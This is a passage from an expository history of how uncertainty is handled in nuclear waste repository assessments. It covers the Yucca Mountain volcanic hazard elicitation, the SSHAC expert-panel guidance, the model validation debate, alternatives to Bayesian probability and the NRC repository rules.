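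In the gradual model, there is one failure every ten years, so the dose is 0.01 mSv a year. In the sudden model, there are two failures a year once they begin, so the dose jumps to 0.2 mSv a year, twice the limit. The analysts give the gradual model a probability of 80%. They can report this in four ways.

| Method | Yearly dose (mSv) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the models by probability | Mean of 0.008 for 100,000 years, then 0.04 | Yes |
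| Run each model separately | 0.01 and 0.2 | Yes for one, no for the other |
| Add an error term to the gradual model | Mean of 0.027, 95th percentile of 0.1 | Yes |
| Adopt the more pessimistic model | 0.01 or 0.2 | Depends on the meaning of "pessimistic" |

Weighting combines both models into a single mean that the regulator can compare with the limit. But neither model predicts a dose of 0.04 mSv, and the mean doesn't show the 20% chance that people will receive twice the limit. The result also depends on the weights, since the mean would exceed the limit if the sudden model had a probability above 50%. Because the weights add up to 100%, they assign no probability to both models being wrong.

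Separate runs show the disagreement clearly, but the regulator must then choose between the results without knowing how likely each one is. The number of runs also grows quickly. DOE's *Viability Assessment of a Repository at Yucca Mountain. Volume 3* (1998) linked eight component models, from water flow above the repository to the behaviour of radionuclides in the human environment. Two credible versions of each component would require 256 runs to cover every combination.

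An error term is an uncertain factor that analysts apply to the result of their preferred model by multiplication. In the table it is lognormal, with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10. The method is useful when analysts suspect a model is wrong but have no alternative, especially if they know how large the errors in similar models have been. Here it leaves out what they know about the sudden model. Under this method, the probability of a dose of 0.2 mSv or more is only 1.6%, compared with 20% under the weighting method, and the dose is still predicted to occur in the first 100,000 years.

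Choosing the pessimistic model for one component, which seems the simplest option, can make the whole repository look safer. A corrosion specialist would call the gradual model pessimistic because its containers last 50,000 years on average, instead of more than 100,000. Yet its peak dose is only a twentieth of the sudden model's, because the failures are spread over a much longer time. Which model is more pessimistic also depends on the period the regulator cares about. Over the first 10,000 years it is the gradual model, since the sudden model has no releases at all. Analysts therefore have to run the whole system before they can call a choice for one component conservative.

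### The 1996 volcanic hazard panel

DOE used the weighting method to estimate how often magma would enter the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Small volcanoes have erupted nearby within the last million years. Each eruption draws on one or more dikes, which are sheets of magma that rise through cracks in the rock, and a dike could cut through the waste tunnels.

In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies a rate by a fraction:

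frequency of intersection = (N / T) × (a / A)

If a region of area A had N eruptions in the past T years, and a is the area in which a new eruption would send magma into the repository, the frequency of such eruptions is (N/T) × (a/A). With five eruptions in a million years across 1,000 square kilometres, and an a of 3 square kilometres, the frequency is 0.000005 × 0.003 per year, or 15 per billion years. CRWMS M&O's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, written by the contractor group that managed the project for DOE, starts from a formula of this kind and then lets the eruption rate vary from place to place.

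The contractors recruited ten specialists in volcanism for what Kevin Coppersmith, a consultant, describes as the first formal expert elicitation for Yucca Mountain. As in NUREG-1150, the specialists discussed the evidence together and then gave their judgements in separate interviews. Each set out the choices in the calculation as a logic tree, with a probability on every branch. They had to decide how far back to count eruptions, how many volcanoes lay hidden under sediment, how long the dikes would be and whether future eruptions would stay in Crater Flat, a nearby valley with several young volcanoes. They reviewed their preliminary results and could revise them.

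A computer followed every path through each tree. It divided the region into squares one kilometre wide, multiplied the eruption rate in each square by the chance that a dike from there would reach the repository, and added the products. This gave a separate distribution for each specialist. The table shows the results from *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, in intersections per billion years.

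| Specialist | Mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 | 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 | 18 |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 | 15 |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 | 31 |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.74 | 35 |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 | 41 |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 | 47 |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 | 78 |
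| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 | 74 |
| All ten, equally weighted | 15 | 0.54 | 49 |

The combined mean was about 1 chance in 67 million per year, or 1.5% over a million years. Duffield's estimate was the lowest because he relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and expected future ones to stay in Crater Flat.

The EPA's cut-off for ignoring unlikely events at WIPP corresponds to 10 events per billion years. Six of the specialists had means above that value and four had means below it, one of them only slightly. An analyst who had consulted a single specialist might therefore have left volcanoes out of the assessment.

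Differences between the specialists accounted for about a third of the total variance. The rest came from each specialist's own uncertainty, and about 40% of that was due to the small number of past eruptions, which makes any estimate of the rate imprecise. The choice between rival models of where eruptions occur contributed 14%, and the four types of model gave means within a factor of two of each other. Treating each eruption as a point instead of a long dike had more effect than the choice of model, lowering the combined mean from 15 to 5.7 per billion years.

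The analysts also tested whether a different panel would have given a different answer. They simulated 1,000 panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, so that some specialists appeared more than once and others not at all. The mean and the 95th percentile changed little, and they concluded that repeating the whole study would not change the result significantly.

This test varied the panel members but gave every simulated panel the same evidence. In 1999 an aerial magnetic survey suggested there might be more buried volcanoes than the specialists had assumed. DOE convened a new elicitation in 2004 and then paid for more surveys, drilling and dating. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008), most of the buried volcanic rock was more than five million years old, and the youngest buried group, about 3.9 million years old, lay 20 to 25 kilometres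 to the south.

The new 90% range was about 0.6 to 100 per billion years, with an upper end twice as high as before. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly, so the central estimate from 1996 had held up well, but the original range was too narrow by the later panel's standards. Ten more years of research had widened the range because specialists had come to consider a broader set of models.

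### Whose uncertainty a panel should represent

After the Livermore and EPRI earthquake estimates disagreed widely, the NRC, DOE and EPRI jointly sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how such gaps arose and how to avoid them. The committee published its guidance in 1997. It concluded that the differences came mainly from the procedures for consulting experts and to a lesser extent from the science.

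The members summarised their advice in a journal article. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, distinguish four kinds of agreement that a panel could aim for:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert gives the same probability distribution.
3. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents them as a group.
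4. They agree that a combined distribution represents the wider scientific community.

SSHAC recommended the fourth. Specialists who disagree about how earthquakes work can often still agree on how divided their field is. The aim is to capture "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that the informed technical community would hold if all of it took part in the study. "Informed" means familiar with the site's data as well as with the subject. Most earthquake specialists will never study that site, so the community is partly hypothetical.

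In the most thorough version of the procedure, a team of two or three people runs the workshops and takes responsibility for the final distribution. The panel members act as evaluators who consider every model, although the team may ask someone to argue temporarily for a particular model so that the others understand it. Each member first gives a personal distribution, then estimates what the whole informed community would think.

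The procedure is also meant to justify equal weights. In theory, equal weights make sense if the experts are equally well informed and are either fully independent or equally dependent on one another. Specialists who trained in the same field and read the same papers are not independent. SSHAC's solution was to give all of them the same data, models and arguments, so that they would at least be equally dependent.

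Budnitz and colleagues use an example from an earlier earthquake study to explain how to handle an extreme opinion. One expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this claim a probability of at least 20%. But if the panel, including that expert, agrees that only about one specialist in a hundred would support the claim, the team can give it a weight of 1%.

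This deals with a weakness of the averaging in NUREG-1150, where one dissenter's estimate could account for nearly all of the mean. But the weight now depends on the panel's guess about what absent colleagues think, and a lone dissenter is occasionally right. A distribution that accurately represents the views of a scientific community will also include the mistakes its members share.

According to Coppersmith, nuclear facilities throughout the United States and in several other countries have since used the SSHAC process. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, written for the NRC by Ake, Munson and colleagues, revised the instructions. The agency later published Xing and Morrow's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which gives general advice on expert elicitation for issues where data are sparse or the processes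 are too complex to model accurately.

### The argument that nobody can validate the models

Regulators and agencies in the 1980s commonly asked for "validated" models. DOE defined validation as showing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) that this was impossible. They treated a groundwater model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove, and used models of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California as examples. Analysts calibrate such models by adjusting the inputs until the results match measurements, and more than one set of inputs can give a match.

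For instance, an analyst might calibrate a simple model against the water levels in a set of wells. The levels depend on the ratio of the rain that soaks into the ground to the permeability of the rock. If the analyst multiplies both by ten, the water levels stay the same, so the analyst can't use them to tell which version is right. But the water moves ten times as fast in the second version, so dissolved waste that would take 50,000 years to reach a village in the first would take 5,000.

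Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, generalised the argument. People can prove statements only about closed systems, such as formal logic, where every component is known. A model of a natural system is open because its inputs come from incomplete measurements, which rely on assumptions and are usually made at a much smaller scale than the blocks of rock in the model. A match with observations does not prove the model right. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home on a sunny day, so finding them there does not prove it is raining. Two errors can also cancel out and make a faulty model look accurate.

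Some hydrologists calibrate a model with half of their data and test it with the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually fits the second half poorly and that the modellers then adjust the inputs again, which makes the test part of the calibration.

They also warn that an error too small to notice over a few decades can become large over a repository's lifetime. Suppose a container's protective layer is 20 millimetres thick and initially corrodes at 0.01 micrometres a year. If the rate stays constant, the layer lasts two million years. If the rate instead grows each year by a thousandth of its initial value, the layer lasts only about 62,000 years. After a ten-year laboratory test, the depth of corrosion in the two cases would differ by half a percent, which is probably less than the measurement error.

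Part of the dispute was about language. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, argued that the word "valid" misleads the public, whatever caveats scientists attach to it. Oreskes and colleagues preferred "confirmation", which is a matter of degree, and suggested that modellers describe a fit as excellent, good, fair or poor. They worried that talk of validation assumed a favourable result. One group working on Yucca Mountain had defined the first step of validation as a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations.

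The logical argument is correct, but it applies to every scientific theory, including those that engineers use to build bridges, so it cannot by itself show that repository models are less trustworthy than others. A better reason for caution is the lack of feedback. Bridge designers have learned from many bridges, including some that collapsed. *Performance Assessments of Geologic Repositories for High-Level Nuclear Waste* (Ewing, 2003) notes that repository analysts have little operating experience to help them correct their models.

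### Partial tests, natural analogues and rival teams

Ghislain de Marsily and several colleagues answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviews that exchange and the thirty years of debate that followed. De Marsily's group pointed out that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously expects to refute, and on Darcy's law, a well-tested relation between water pressure and flow. The uncertain parts are the inputs and the layout of the rock. Modellers can test those by predicting data they did not use in calibration. A successful prediction increases confidence in the model but never provides certainty.

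The value of such a test depends on how different the new conditions are. The hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed a series of increasingly difficult tests for models of rivers. In the easiest, a modeller calibrates on one period and predicts another, while a harder one involves calibrating on dry years and predicting wet ones. The harder test is closer to what a repository model has to do. CRWMS M&O's *Total System Performance Assessment for the Site Recommendation* (2000) assumed that Yucca Mountain's present climate is among the driest it will ever have. Almost all the measurements therefore came from conditions drier than those the model had to predict.

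Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that it is useful to compare old predictions with events some years later. Repository operators could do this for some processes. At Yucca Mountain, the rock around the waste would reach its highest temperature within decades to centuries, so monitoring could test the heating models, but not predictions about containers that should last for many thousands of years.

Andréassian proposes judging a model's predictions separately from its explanation of how the system works. A model can predict well for the wrong reasons, or explain a process correctly and still predict badly because its inputs are poor. The distinction is especially important for repositories, where forecasts extend far beyond the data. A good record of short-term predictions gives little reason to trust such a forecast unless the model also describes the right process.

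Natural analogues provide evidence over much longer times. The best known is Oklo in Gabon, where uranium deposits sustained natural nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago. Geologists can measure how far the uranium and the reaction products have moved since. Oreskes and colleagues accept analogues as a form of confirmation, and DOE's contractors used them to build confidence in their models of slow processes. But geologists can study only the deposits that survived, so the sample favours places where the rock held its uranium well. Analogues also provide less evidence about modern materials. The design in the 2000 assessment relied on containers with an outer layer of nickel alloy, under titanium shields, and nobody has a record of how such manufactured metals behave over 100,000 years.

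Analysts can also ask independent teams to model the same case. The international DECOVALEX project has done this since 1992, mostly with laboratory and underground experiments on how heat, water and stress interact in rock. In its round from 2020 to 2023, teams also compared performance assessments of imaginary repositories in crystalline rock and salt. Differences between teams can expose programming errors and ambiguous instructions, and show how much the result depends on choices that a single team might make without noticing. Agreement is harder to interpret, because teams will agree more closely if the organisers specify the shape of the repository, the processes and most of the inputs than if each team starts from the raw site data. The teams may also share a mistaken idea about how the rock behaves.

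### The peer review of the 1998 viability assessment

DOE's 1998 viability assessment let outside specialists examine a complete set of linked models for Yucca Mountain. The contractors appointed a panel of six to write an independent critique, which appeared in February 1999 as *Peer Review of the Total System Performance Assessment-Viability Assessment* (Budnitz, Ewing and colleagues, 1999). Robert Budnitz had also served on the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study and on SSHAC. Rodney Ewing, a geologist at the University of Michigan, later became one of the best-known critics of performance assessment.

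The panel reviewed the reliability of the results and the improvements since earlier assessments, and listed approaches that might understate the dose. WISE News Communique (1999), an anti-nuclear newsletter, reported that the panel considered the model's reliability limited because of uncertainty about container corrosion, earthquakes and the effect of climate change on rainfall. It quoted the panel's conclusion that predicting the behaviour of the waste "may be beyond the analytical capabilities of any scientific and engineering team".

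This criticism is more serious than the Lewis group's complaint about narrow error bounds, which analysts could try to fix. If the processes are too complex for any team to predict, wider input distributions will not help. However, Ewing said in University of Michigan News' *Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site* that he was not calling the site unsafe and that he objected to using the assessment as the only criterion.

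### Whether performance assessment is enough

Ewing, Konikow and two other specialists debated the question in *Performance assessments of nuclear waste repositories* (Ewing and colleagues, 1999), written as a dialogue between two "skeptics" and two "proponents". The skeptics accept that a performance assessment helps to organise research on a site, but they call the process essentially unscientific. They argue that uncertainty about the models can be so large that the results are trustworthy only over short periods, which defeats the purpose of a long-term repository.

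The proponents regard performance assessment as engineering analysis, which applies existing knowledge to a public decision. They agree that it is not science in the usual sense, since it does not try to discover anything new about nature. Nearly all the science enters when analysts build the component models. The proponents think simple models that scientists find acceptable can give regulators useful and objective information. All four conclude that the value of an assessment lies between the two positions and depends on how well people know the site, how faithfully the models represent real processes and how far into the future they extrapolate.

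Ewing gave a fuller version of his criticism to a federal commission on nuclear waste. Ewing (2011), in *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, accepts that performance assessment is a necessary part of the regulatory process but denies that it is sufficient to show that a site is safe. He lists several reasons:

- The analysis links dozens of models and, at WIPP, more than a thousand inputs, so even specialists find it hard to review.
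- Analysts have to simplify each model before they can link them, and may lose the behaviour that matters.
- An optimistic assumption about one barrier can hide the importance of another. If the containers last long enough in the model, for example, it hardly seems to matter how quickly the waste inside would dissolve.
- Linked models can interact in ways that nobody expects.

DOE's contractors had defended simplification in their 2000 assessment, arguing that a very detailed model would take too long to run hundreds of times and could imply more knowledge than the data support. This is a reasonable defense when the details are unknown, but it does not justify removing a known complication only to save computing time.

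Ewing proposed using different kinds of evidence for different periods. For the first few thousand years, he would keep numerical dose limits and also require several barriers that work independently. If the containers are expected to last 5,000 years and the limit applies for 2,000, the applicant would still have to show that the repository meets the limit without the containers. This would expose an optimistic assumption about the containers, but it would not rule out a shared weakness among the remaining barriers, such as unusual water chemistry that both dissolves the waste faster and helps it travel through the rock.

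For longer periods, Ewing would replace the numerical test with a safety case, an argument that combines several kinds of evidence about where each long-lived element will go. Analysts could still calculate doses to understand how the repository works, but a calculated dose in the year 1,000,000 would no longer decide whether the repository passes. Regulators would rely less on numbers that Ewing considers barely believable, but they would lose a fixed standard that an applicant can fail and would need another way to decide when an argument is good enough.

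## Whether lack of knowledge should be expressed as a probability, from 1990

In 1996, the volcano specialists assigned probabilities even to competing theories of where eruptions occur. Such probabilities are not based on repeated trials. Some risk analysts consider this a proper use of probability. Others object that it makes ignorance look like knowledge, and have proposed replacing or supplementing probability.

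### The Bayesian case

In a 1990 article in *Science*, George Apostolakis wrote that there is "only one kind of uncertainty", which comes from not knowing whether a statement is true. On this view, probability always measures a degree of belief, even for a coin toss. Flage, Aven and colleagues quote the passage in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (2014) and describe a common scale for such beliefs. An analyst who gives an event a probability of 0.3 is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100.

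Bayes' theorem fixes how the number should change when evidence E arrives:

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

P(A) is the probability of A before seeing the evidence, P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) called himself an "extremist Bayesian". He regarded Bayes' theorem as the definition of logical thinking and saw no deficiency in traditional probability that newer theories needed to repair. He also denied that probability in this sense is mere opinion. He argued that two people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same number, so he preferred the name "evidence-based" probability.

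The approach puts test results, expert judgement and chance on one scale, and new data can update all of it. It also offers an answer to the complaint that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of knowledge, because the distribution behind the probability reflects how much the analyst knows. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.5 both to heads on an ordinary coin and to "up" on an unfamiliar device that lands either up or down. The analyst's knowledge of coins is equivalent to 200 earlier tosses, half of them heads, while the knowledge of the device is equivalent to only two, one of them up. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is (100 + 10) / (200 + 10), or 52%. After ten ups in a row, the probability of another is (1 + 10) / (2 + 10), or 92%.

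Kaplan's claim that evidence determines the probability is harder to defend in practice. The volcano specialists discussed the same data together, yet their mean estimates differed by a factor of about 20. When there are data on only a few eruptions, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which Bayes' theorem does not supply.

### Why Bayesians still separate chance from ignorance

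Apostolakis defended sorting uncertainties into aleatory and epistemic as a convenience, even if every uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and the NRC lecture slides take the same position. An analyst who treats coin tosses as chance can use the standard formula for repeated trials and express all doubt about the coin as uncertainty about one quantity, its long-run fraction of heads. Other people can then debate the evidence for that quantity. The separation also helps prevent mistakes such as drawing a different failure rate for each of two identical pumps.

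SSHAC, the earthquake committee, also relied on the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A National Academies panel that reviewed SSHAC's guidance objected that the theoretical result cited there showed neither how to separate the two in practice nor how to make decisions under epistemic uncertainty. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2013), in *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, argue that anyone who believes the distinction is real needs a consistent and defensible basis for classifying each input.

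In *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford, described six ways to handle uncertainty, numbered from 0 to 5, and treated the separation as the most demanding. The Cassini dispute provides an example of each.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example from Cassini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, without an estimate of its size | Plutonium could escape in an accident |
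| 1 | The worst case | Kaku's accident, with all the fuel hitting rock upwind of a large city |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | NASA's "maximum" case of 1995 |
| 3 | A best estimate | NASA's "expectation" case of 1995 |
| 4 | One distribution that mixes chance and ignorance | The calculation in which everything varied at once |
| 5 | A family of curves that keeps them apart | The exceedance curves for different confidence levels |

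Paté-Cornell did not recommend level 5 for every decision. If a hazard is cheap to remove, level 0 may be enough. Levels 1 and 2, like other conservative estimates, can mislead people ranking hazards. If one hazard has a mean of 1 death and an upper bound of 100, and another has a mean of 2 and an upper bound of 10, ranking them by upper bound reverses their order by mean. Level 4 is enough for someone who needs only the total uncertainty, but level 5 also shows how much of it further research could remove.

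### The case against a single distribution

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, thinks that even a careful probability can hide how little evidence supports it. Aven (2010) imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gives a diver on offshore oil projects a 1% chance of health problems over the next 30 years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested otherwise, but many divers later became seriously ill. The analyst's 1% came mostly from a lack of evidence, but it looked the same as a 1% based on decades of medical records.

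A Bayesian can reply that the analyst should have reported a wide distribution for the rate of illness, as with the unfamiliar device. That would have helped if the analyst had thought of the ways diving could cause lasting harm and the decision-makers had seen the distribution.

Flage and colleagues add that in textbook decision theory, one person both judges the probabilities and makes the choice. In public decisions such as repository licensing, specialists produce the numbers, and politicians, regulators and neighbours use them. These users do not share the specialists' background knowledge, so they cannot tell how much of a probability comes from data and how much from assumptions.

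The objection is strongest when an expert can give only a range. In *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, Aven and Zio (2010) argue that a range does not justify choosing a uniform distribution, or any other single distribution, over it.

### Two inputs and nothing but a range

Suppose a structure has two uncertain inputs, x and y, and the analyst knows only that each lies between 0 and 1. The structure fails if x + y exceeds 1.8.

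Many analysts would give each input a uniform distribution and treat the two as independent. The possible pairs then form a square with sides of 1, and the failures occupy a triangle in one corner with two sides of 0.2. The probability of failure is the triangle's area, 0.2 × 0.2 / 2, or 2%.

The ranges alone do not support that figure. Failure is certain if both inputs are 0.95 and impossible if both are 0.5. An analyst who assumes nothing beyond the ranges can say only that the probability of failure lies between 0 and 1.

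An analyst with slightly more information can use a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of cumulative curves giving the lowest and highest probability that the input is below each possible value. The true distribution can have any shape between them. For instance, specialists may agree only that each input has at least a 90% chance of being 0.8 or less. Neither input can be more than 1, so failure requires both to exceed 0.8. The probability of failure is therefore at most 10%, or at most 1% if the inputs are also independent.

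| What the analyst assumes | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Only the ranges | 0 to 1 |
| At least a 90% chance that each input is 0.8 or less | 0 to 0.10 |
| The same, and the inputs are independent | 0 to 0.01 |
| Uniform distributions, with any relationship between the inputs | 0 to 0.20 |
| Uniform distributions, independent | 0.02 |
| Uniform distributions for x² and y², independent | 0.07 |

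The last row shows a weakness of using a uniform distribution to represent ignorance. If someone knows only that x is between 0 and 1, all they know about x² is that it is also between 0 and 1. They have no better reason to spread the probability evenly over x than over x², yet the choice changes the answer by more than a factor of three.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and failure above a total of 9, still 90% of the maximum, independent uniform distributions give a failure probability of about 1 in 3.6 million, while the interval for that probability is still 0 to 1. The analyst knows no more about any input than before but is now almost certain that the structure is safe, because low values of some inputs nearly always offset high values of others.

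But a regulator who must approve or reject the structure can do little with bounds of 0 to 1. Bounds settle the matter only when they exclude one of the answers. If a test showed that x could not exceed 0.7, the total could not exceed 1.7 and failure would be impossible. Aven and Zio also report the criticism that giving very wide bounds deprives the decision-maker of the specialists' judgement. Someone who knows less will then have to make that judgement.

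Flage and colleagues found that intervals are also hard to obtain from experts. A person who hesitates to give an event a probability of 0.3 may find it no easier to choose 0.2 and 0.5 as the limits, and then has two arbitrary numbers to justify. Defenders of single probabilities compare stating one to recording a length. If a ruler shows only that the length is between 3.126 and 3.135, people record 3.13. The comparison works when the imprecision is small, but it helps little when the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

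### Belief and plausibility

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows an analyst to leave some belief uncommitted. The belief in a statement, Bel(A), measures the evidence that supports it. The plausibility, Pl(A), is whatever the evidence against it leaves open:

Bel(A) + Bel(not A) ≤ 1 and Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Aven and Zio illustrate evidence theory with a diagnostic tool that is right 90% of the time and indicates that a system has failed. The belief in failure is 0.9. The belief that the system still works is 0, since the tool provides no evidence for that, and the remaining 0.1 is uncommitted. The plausibility of failure is therefore 1. If no belief is left uncommitted, belief and plausibility are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

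The 0.9 can mislead anyone who has further information. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 such systems have failed. The tool will correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 that work, so only 9 of the 108 flagged systems, about 8%, have failed. Evidence theory can also include the failure record, and its standard rule for combining evidence then gives a belief of about 0.09. The two approaches disagree mainly when there is no such record, because a Bayesian must then make one up.

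Another alternative, possibility theory, grades each value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (unsurprising). Aven and Zio report a comparison of methods for assessing q, the probability that a reactor's standby liquid control system would fail when needed. This system is a backup means of shutting the reactor down.

- With probability distributions for all the component failure rates, the mean of q was 0.018 and its 95th percentile 0.060.
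- With possibility functions for all of them, q had at least a 95% chance of lying between 0.0012 and 0.073.
- With a mixture of the two, q had at least a 95% chance of being below 0.048. The chance that it was below 0.01 was somewhere between 21% and 61%.

All three methods would satisfy a regulator who wanted 95% confidence that q was below 0.1. A regulator who cared about 0.01 would get no clear answer from the mixed method, and the analysts would have to decide whether they could honestly narrow that range.

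### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Aven's own proposal keeps the probability and adds a description of the knowledge behind it. Flage and colleagues set out a simple version. Knowledge is weak if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- Specialists do not understand the process well, or their models predict it poorly.

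Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate enough. Otherwise it is medium. The analyst also checks how much the result would change if each assumption were wrong, since a doubtful assumption matters little if the result hardly depends on it.

Aven's simplified event tree for a natural gas plant near Stavanger shows why this check is useful. There is a 0.5% chance of a leak. In 30% of leaks, the gas ignites immediately, before it can reach anyone. In the rest, it has a 20% chance of igniting later and killing five or ten people. The expected number of deaths is 0.0056. In the plant's actual risk assessment, the analysts assumed that gas would always ignite immediately if a passing ship hit a tanker at the quay. If the same assumption covered every leak in the simplified tree, the expected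 number of deaths would be zero. A reader who saw only the zero could not tell that it depended on assuming immediate ignition.

The overall grade is less useful for a repository. A single weakness is enough for a grade of "weak", and almost any assessment that covers a million years will have one, so two very different sites could easily get the same grade. Grading the assumptions one by one gives a regulator more information. Even then, the scheme has no rule for how much extra safety margin weak knowledge should require.

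### The reply from decision theory

In *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015) object to defining risk without reference to a decision, because the analysis then loses its practical purpose. They show that Kaplan and Garrick's triplets fit into standard decision theory, using the licensing of a nuclear plant as an example.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plant brings a benefit of 100, an accident causes a loss of 10,000, and refusing the licence brings a benefit of 60. If the probability of an accident is p, granting the licence brings 100 − 10,000p on average, which is more than 60 only when p is below 0.004. A regulator who cares about the average and refuses the licence is acting as if p were above 0.004, even if no one has stated a probability. An interval for p from 0.001 to 0.003 would be enough to approve the plant, but one from 0.001 to 0.01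 would not settle the question.

Suppose two models give p as 0.001 and 0.01, and the analysts assign them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average p is 0.0028, so the licence is worth 72 and the regulator should grant it. Under this classical rule, the split between chance and ignorance does not affect the choice.

Decision theorists have also developed rules for people who dislike unknown odds more than known ones, and Borgonovo and colleagues recommend some of these "robust" criteria for risk analysis. The most cautious rules rate each option by the model that gives it the worst result. The licence is then worth 0, and the regulator should refuse it. Decision theory therefore does not require a single averaged probability. However, the cautious rule gives great influence to whoever draws up the list of models, since one far-fetched model with p = 0.5 could block any plant.

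### What regulators use

US regulators have largely adopted the Bayesian approach. The NRC treats uncertain failure rates as probability distributions, and its lecture slides mention possibility theory only as an idea that people in the wider risk community have argued for. At WIPP, the EPA's test of the mean exceedance curve requires the applicant to assign a distribution to every uncertain input. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, NASA built its risk management handbook around Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

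Critics of expressing lack of knowledge as a probability acknowledge that their alternatives are not ready to replace it. Aven and Zio expect that decision-makers would usually reject the alternatives as more confusing than helpful. Flage and colleagues recommend keeping exact probabilities when knowledge is poor, describing that knowledge alongside them, and adding intervals only where the experts' information naturally comes as intervals.

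The NRC already does something similar for model uncertainty. According to its slides, analysts must describe this uncertainty but need not quantify it, and they usually rely on widely accepted models and test how the result changes under other plausible assumptions. Conservative assumptions also resemble interval analysis, because the analyst replaces a distribution with a value from its pessimistic end. But interval analysis covers the whole range of each input, so the analyst does not have to know which end is pessimistic.

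## How the Yucca Mountain rules dealt with uncertainty, 1983 to 2009

The NRC did not always use probability distributions to judge repositories. In 1983 it issued technical rules for any American repository for spent reactor fuel and high-level waste, as part 60 of its regulations. Performance assessment was then in its infancy, according to a staff history, the NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*. Nobody had yet calculated how a particular site and design would perform, so the NRC set a numerical limit for each of three parts of the system:

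- The containers had to hold essentially all the waste for a period that the NRC would choose, between 300 and 1,000 years.
- After that period, no more than about 1 part in 100,000 of each radionuclide could leave the engineered barriers each year.
- Before anyone buried waste there, groundwater at the site had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the repository to the accessible environment.

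These limits applied in addition to the EPA's overall standard for releases. Their advantage was that an applicant could test each limit with a small part of the evidence, so a mistake about corrosion did not affect the result for groundwater.

But the limits were only loosely related to safety. Suppose groundwater takes 900 years to leave one site and 1,100 years to leave another. At the first site, plutonium sticks to the rock and moves a thousand times more slowly than the water, so it takes 900,000 years to leave. At the second, it moves with the water. Only the second site passes the groundwater test, although the first holds its plutonium about 800 times as long.

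### From barrier limits to a dose limit

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the only site for DOE to study. Some members worried that the EPA's release limits, which now apply at WIPP, had too little to do with health. In 1992 Congress exempted Yucca Mountain from those limits and told the EPA to write a new standard "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences.

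In 1995, the Academy's committee recommended a limit on the risk to the people most exposed and suggested a yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million as a starting point. It also advised against numerical limits for separate barriers.

The NRC followed this advice in 2001 with part 63 of its regulations, which applies only to Yucca Mountain. DOE had to show that the whole system would meet a dose limit, but no individual barrier had to meet a numerical limit of its own. DOE also had to use both natural and engineered barriers, describe how well each important barrier works and how uncertain that is, and give the technical basis for the description. Nevada challenged the rule, but the court upheld the NRC's decision to drop the old limits.

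The new approach moved nearly all the uncertainty into one calculation, where a strong barrier can make up for a weak one. This approach is more closely related to safety but protects less against mistakes in the calculation. The description of each barrier has to be consistent with the performance assessment, so if DOE overestimates the life of its containers, the same error can appear in both. The 1983 groundwater limit was a check that did not depend on the containers.

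Part 63 also limits the harm that wrong assumptions could do during the first decades. DOE must keep testing its assumptions while it builds and fills the repository, and it must be able to retrieve the waste until the NRC has reviewed the results. The tests could reveal an unexpected flow of water, for instance, but probably not a form of corrosion that takes 50,000 years to matter.

### Ten thousand years or a million

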